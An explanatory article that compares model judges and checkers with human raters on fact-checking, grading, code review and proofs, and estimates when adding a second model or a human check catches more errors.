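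Another result makes the critic look better than it should. The team ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem and a second contractor reviewed the answer with its report, the contractor lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique did so in only 6%. Only the 24% figure is limited to answers the critic had flagged, so part of the difference shows that the critic was good at choosing what to recheck. Some contractors may also have deferred to a persuasive complaint.

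### SAFE and agreement with annotators

Wei and colleagues built the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) in 2024 to check each fact in a long answer, a job that people had done before. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with Google searches, so it has outside evidence but depends on a fairly weak model to interpret it.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compares the checker SAFE with three human annotators on 786 facts from model-written biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority of the annotators on 84.5% of the facts. A simpler checker, BAFE, agreed on 89.3%, although it ran one search per fact, compared with SAFE's five. SAFE cost $0.49 and took almost 29 minutes per biography.

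SAFE and the annotators agreed on 84.5% of the facts and disagreed on 122, but the agreement rate does not show which side was right about those. Agreement also depends on where each side looked. The annotators in this study could search the whole internet, but those in an earlier one had to work from preset Wikipedia pages. A checker that found support for a fact elsewhere could have disagreed with those annotators and been correct. Measuring accuracy requires checking the sources for the disputed facts, and for a sample of the undisputed ones in case both sides made the same mistake.

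### Two kinds of judge with the same departures from human raters

Human ratings are an even weaker reference when the question is a matter of degree. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges on 5,003 ratings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Three were ordinary language models, which reason before they answer. The other two, Jev and Decider, were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The researchers expected such different designs to make different mistakes.

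The language models repeated most of the confident errors made by Jev and Decider. The team took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded ratings, counting any departure from the human label as an error. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about half if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For Decider, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time, compared with an expected 48%. Referring a decision model's unsure cases to a language model therefore added little accuracy. Even with the best possible threshold, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

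Many of these "errors" may not be real errors, so they don't necessarily show that the models share a blind spot. Where several people had rated the same text, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on ratings those people disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the instructions given to the judges. Only ten of the errors were on unanimous ratings, and these are harder to dismiss.

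Agreement with human labels can be a poor measure of how well a checker judges. On one set of chatbot replies, a program that always gave the same rating for each criterion matched the human label 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models. On a set of student essays, almost half of the labels lay exactly between two levels before rounding. Decider appeared to mark the essays almost half a level too low when the researchers rounded those labels up, but not too low at all when they rounded them down.

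People often agree with each other only slightly more than they agree with a model. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graph theory, two experts' assessments of model answers had an agreement score of 0.57, while the model judge's agreement with each of three experts was between 0.48 and 0.51. A judge cannot be expected to agree with people much more than they agree with each other. However, two checkers with the same agreement score can still be wrong about entirely different answers.

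#### Length and noise

Human ratings sometimes look better than a model's for a partly statistical reason. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had three model judges and 151 people rate the behaviour of 25 models. The model judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's ratings. The statement they rated was about unrequested elaboration, so a judge that responds mostly to length will penalise long answers that needed to be long.

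However, the human ratings were also much noisier. Contreras estimated their reliability at 0.31, where 1 would mean no noise. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which raises the human ratings' correlation with length from 0.44 to about 0.79. People still followed length less closely than the judges did, but noise could explain most of the apparent difference. Human and model ratings of the 25 models had an average correlation of 0.51, which is too low for one to replace the other.

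### When the human reference is wrong

Errors in the reference labels can make a good checker look bad. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) shows how much this can matter for short programs. If 10% of the programs under review had a defect, 59% of the model reviewers' rejections would have been of correct code, according to one set of reference labels. After further adjudication of the labels, the figure was 35% for the same reviewer verdicts.

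Disagreements between model judges and human graders are hard to settle with another model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a rule that combined three verdicts from model judges disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either side's marks. It agreed with the judges on 18 and with the human on 22. This suggests many of the disputes were not simple mistakes by the judges, but GPT-5.5 may share some of their errors.

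In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model judge flagged 29 AI-written proofs as wrong, and two human experts who reviewed them confirmed 26 of the errors. The other three proofs showed exactly what the statement asked for. The judge had compared them with a human proof that covered an extra case, and mistook the absence of that case for an error. The experts could see the judge's explanation, which may have made them more likely to agree, but they still rejected it in these three cases.

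#### Physics problems with faulty answer keys

The clearest case comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each with a solution that ended in a number or expression too complicated to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers converted the answers to numerical form so they could mark them without a model judge.

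OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially appeared to get several problems wrong. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of about $2.30 per problem.

A team that had trusted the original answer key would have recorded correct answers as failures. The better the model, the more such mistakes distort the result. Suppose that 4 of 100 answers in a key are wrong. A model that fails on two other problems will appear to fail on six, and four of those apparent failures will come from errors in the key. The same four errors would barely change the measured failure rate of a model that fails on half of the problems.

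The episode is also a good example of two sources checking each other. When they disagreed with Astra, the experts went back to their derivations and found the mistakes rather than simply deferring to it. Comparing answers could not have exposed a mistake that an expert and the model had both made, and this possibility is not negligible because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve the problems.

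### What people and models notice

Even with a sound reference, a single detection rate does not show the large differences in what people and models look for. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares reviews of the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. About 25% of human comments concerned something missing from the file, compared with 5% of AI comments. Formatting accounted for 3% of human comments and 19% of AI comments. In 109 of the 139 cases where both reviewed the same AI-written file, people raised a concern that the AI had missed.

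In a further test, three AI reviewers with access to the whole repository together found 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had validated. That is very low, but the AI reviewers got no credit for valid problems that people had missed, and people reviewing the same files afresh might not have found all 1,912 either.

In medicine too, model judges are particularly poor at noticing omissions, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports for AI-written clinical notes. Changing the prompt, the number of votes or the form of the answer did not produce a usable detector. The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues also missed most omissions, but they were no worse at finding omissions than at finding other errors. The comparison is only rough because the two groups worked on different material.

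Models have the advantage where the evidence is tedious to read. Several of the scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* were impressed that AI reviewers had opened a paper's code and found faults in it, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have done so. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) similarly reports that human reviewers concentrated on broader judgements while models listed technical faults. Different models also found partly different errors, and together they caught 83% of the planted errors, compared with 72% for the best single model.

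*QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that model judges could identify a fatal flaw in a university-level mathematical proof and still award generous partial credit, where human experts would penalise the whole argument. A pipeline can partly avoid this by asking whether the proof contains a fatal flaw instead of asking for a mark. Better procedures also help. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes one that raised a model's agreement with human evaluation of code in research-level proofs from 54% to 63%, which still leaves disagreement in more than a third of cases.

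### One hundred errors that the first check missed

These differences matter most when a pipeline already has a model checker and its designer wants to add another check. Suppose the generator makes 250 errors, and the first model checker catches 150 and misses 100. The designer can add a second model that catches 70% of all errors or a person who catches 40%. The second model tends to miss the same errors as the first, while the person's misses are unrelated to the first model's.

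| | All 250 errors | The 150 already caught | The 100 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model catches | 175 | 140 | 35 |
| Person catches | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The person adds more new catches than the second model, despite a lower overall catch rate, because 140 of the second model's 175 catches duplicate the first model's. If the pipeline had no other check, the second model would be a much better choice than the person.

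The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the two models' misses have a correlation of about 0.62 by the shared-error formula. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives figures from a real pair. One review by each of two models found 56 and 64 of 150 known errors, with 35 in common. The longer list contained 29 of the 94 errors missing from the shorter one, or 31%, although it contained 43% of the errors overall. That corresponds to a correlation of only 0.31. With that correlation, the second model in the example would catch about 53 of the 100 missed errors, comfortably more than the person. (Two reviews by the same model found 64 errors between them, so changing models was clearly worthwhile.)

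A person's misses are usually related to a model's, too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes a way to audit doctors and models together, notes that mammogram lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. If the correlation between the person and the first model were 0.1, the person would catch 34 of the 100 errors instead of 40, one fewer than the second model. A person with the peer reviewers' detection rate of 29% would catch fewer than the second model even with no correlation.

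The person must also not know that the first check approved the output. The very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when a suggestion was wrong, and a model's approval is also a suggestion. If the approval halved the person's detection rate, they would catch 20 of the 100.

The case for adding a human check depends on how many errors the human and the model both miss. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends having the clinician and the model assess the same cases and counting these shared misses. This requires cases with known answers, and the team has to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, but the count is a much better basis for choosing a second checker than two separate accuracy figures.

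### Where to spend scarce human checks

Because the 100 missed errors are not labeled, the person has to read every output that the first check accepted to look for them. If there are 1,000 such outputs and each takes five minutes, the person would spend 83 hours to catch 40 errors, or about two hours per error caught.

A ranking can make this cheaper. When Gorbett and colleagues ranked jointly accepted claims by risk, 23% of the riskiest tenth were false, compared with 10% overall. A ranking that good would change the figures as follows:

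| Outputs the person reads | Time | Errors among them | Errors caught | Time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 83 hours | 100 | 40 | 125 minutes |
| The riskiest 100 | 8 hours | 23 | 9 | 54 minutes |
| 100 at random | 8 hours | 10 | 4 | 125 minutes |

Reading the riskiest outputs catches errors efficiently, but it leaves 77 errors in the outputs nobody reads, including those about which the models were confidently wrong. Some random checks are therefore worth doing, even though they are less efficient, because they are the only way to estimate how many errors remain. The estimate has to allow for errors the person misses. If the person catches 40% of errors and raises no false alarms, finding 4 errors in 100 outputs means the error rate is about 10%. The team can measure the person's detection rate by mixing in outputs with known errors, preferably real ones.

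The cost of an undetected error determines how much checking is worthwhile. Lijo models checking as a search in which an error takes κ minutes to find on average, *R* minutes to repair if found and *c* minutes to deal with later if missed. Checking pays only if the chance of an error is above:

κ / (*c* − *R*)

With κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the threshold is about 0.85%, and outputs with a 10% chance of error are worth checking for about 12 minutes each. If a missed error wastes only an hour, the threshold rises to 10% and the same outputs are not worth checking.

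In the model, as long as the error rate stays above the threshold, a better generator reduces checking time but not the share of outputs that end up wrong, because a person who expects fewer errors rationally checks less. Making errors easier to find lowers that share. This favours spending money on sources, tests and clear layouts for reviewers, as well as on better generators.

Lijo's formula assumes that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. The reviewers who missed bugs because they did not know a library would probably not have found them with another hour, and the peer reviewers missed most of the planted errors despite spending two hours per manuscript. For errors of that kind, a specialist or separate evidence is a better use of money than more reviewing time.

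Models can also direct a reviewer's attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in half of its recommendations. Half of the physicians also received a reminder of ChatGPT's measured accuracy and, for each case, a coloured light based on ratings from models in three other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians. The trial does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the light. If all the models share an error, the light will be green even though the recommendation is wrong.

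Several human checks in sequence can bring error rates very low when the task allows it. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, single models had word error rates between 4.4% and 14.1%. After one round of human correction, the two parallel sets of transcriptions had rates of 0.8% and 3.0%. After a final reviewer compared the two sets, the rate was 0.3%. The reviewer caught mistakes by both the annotators and the models, but two errors went undetected at every stage.

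Lijo calculates that a team hoping to stop checking would need 352 outputs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. This assumes that the human auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only 40% of errors, the same result lets the team be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 2.1%.
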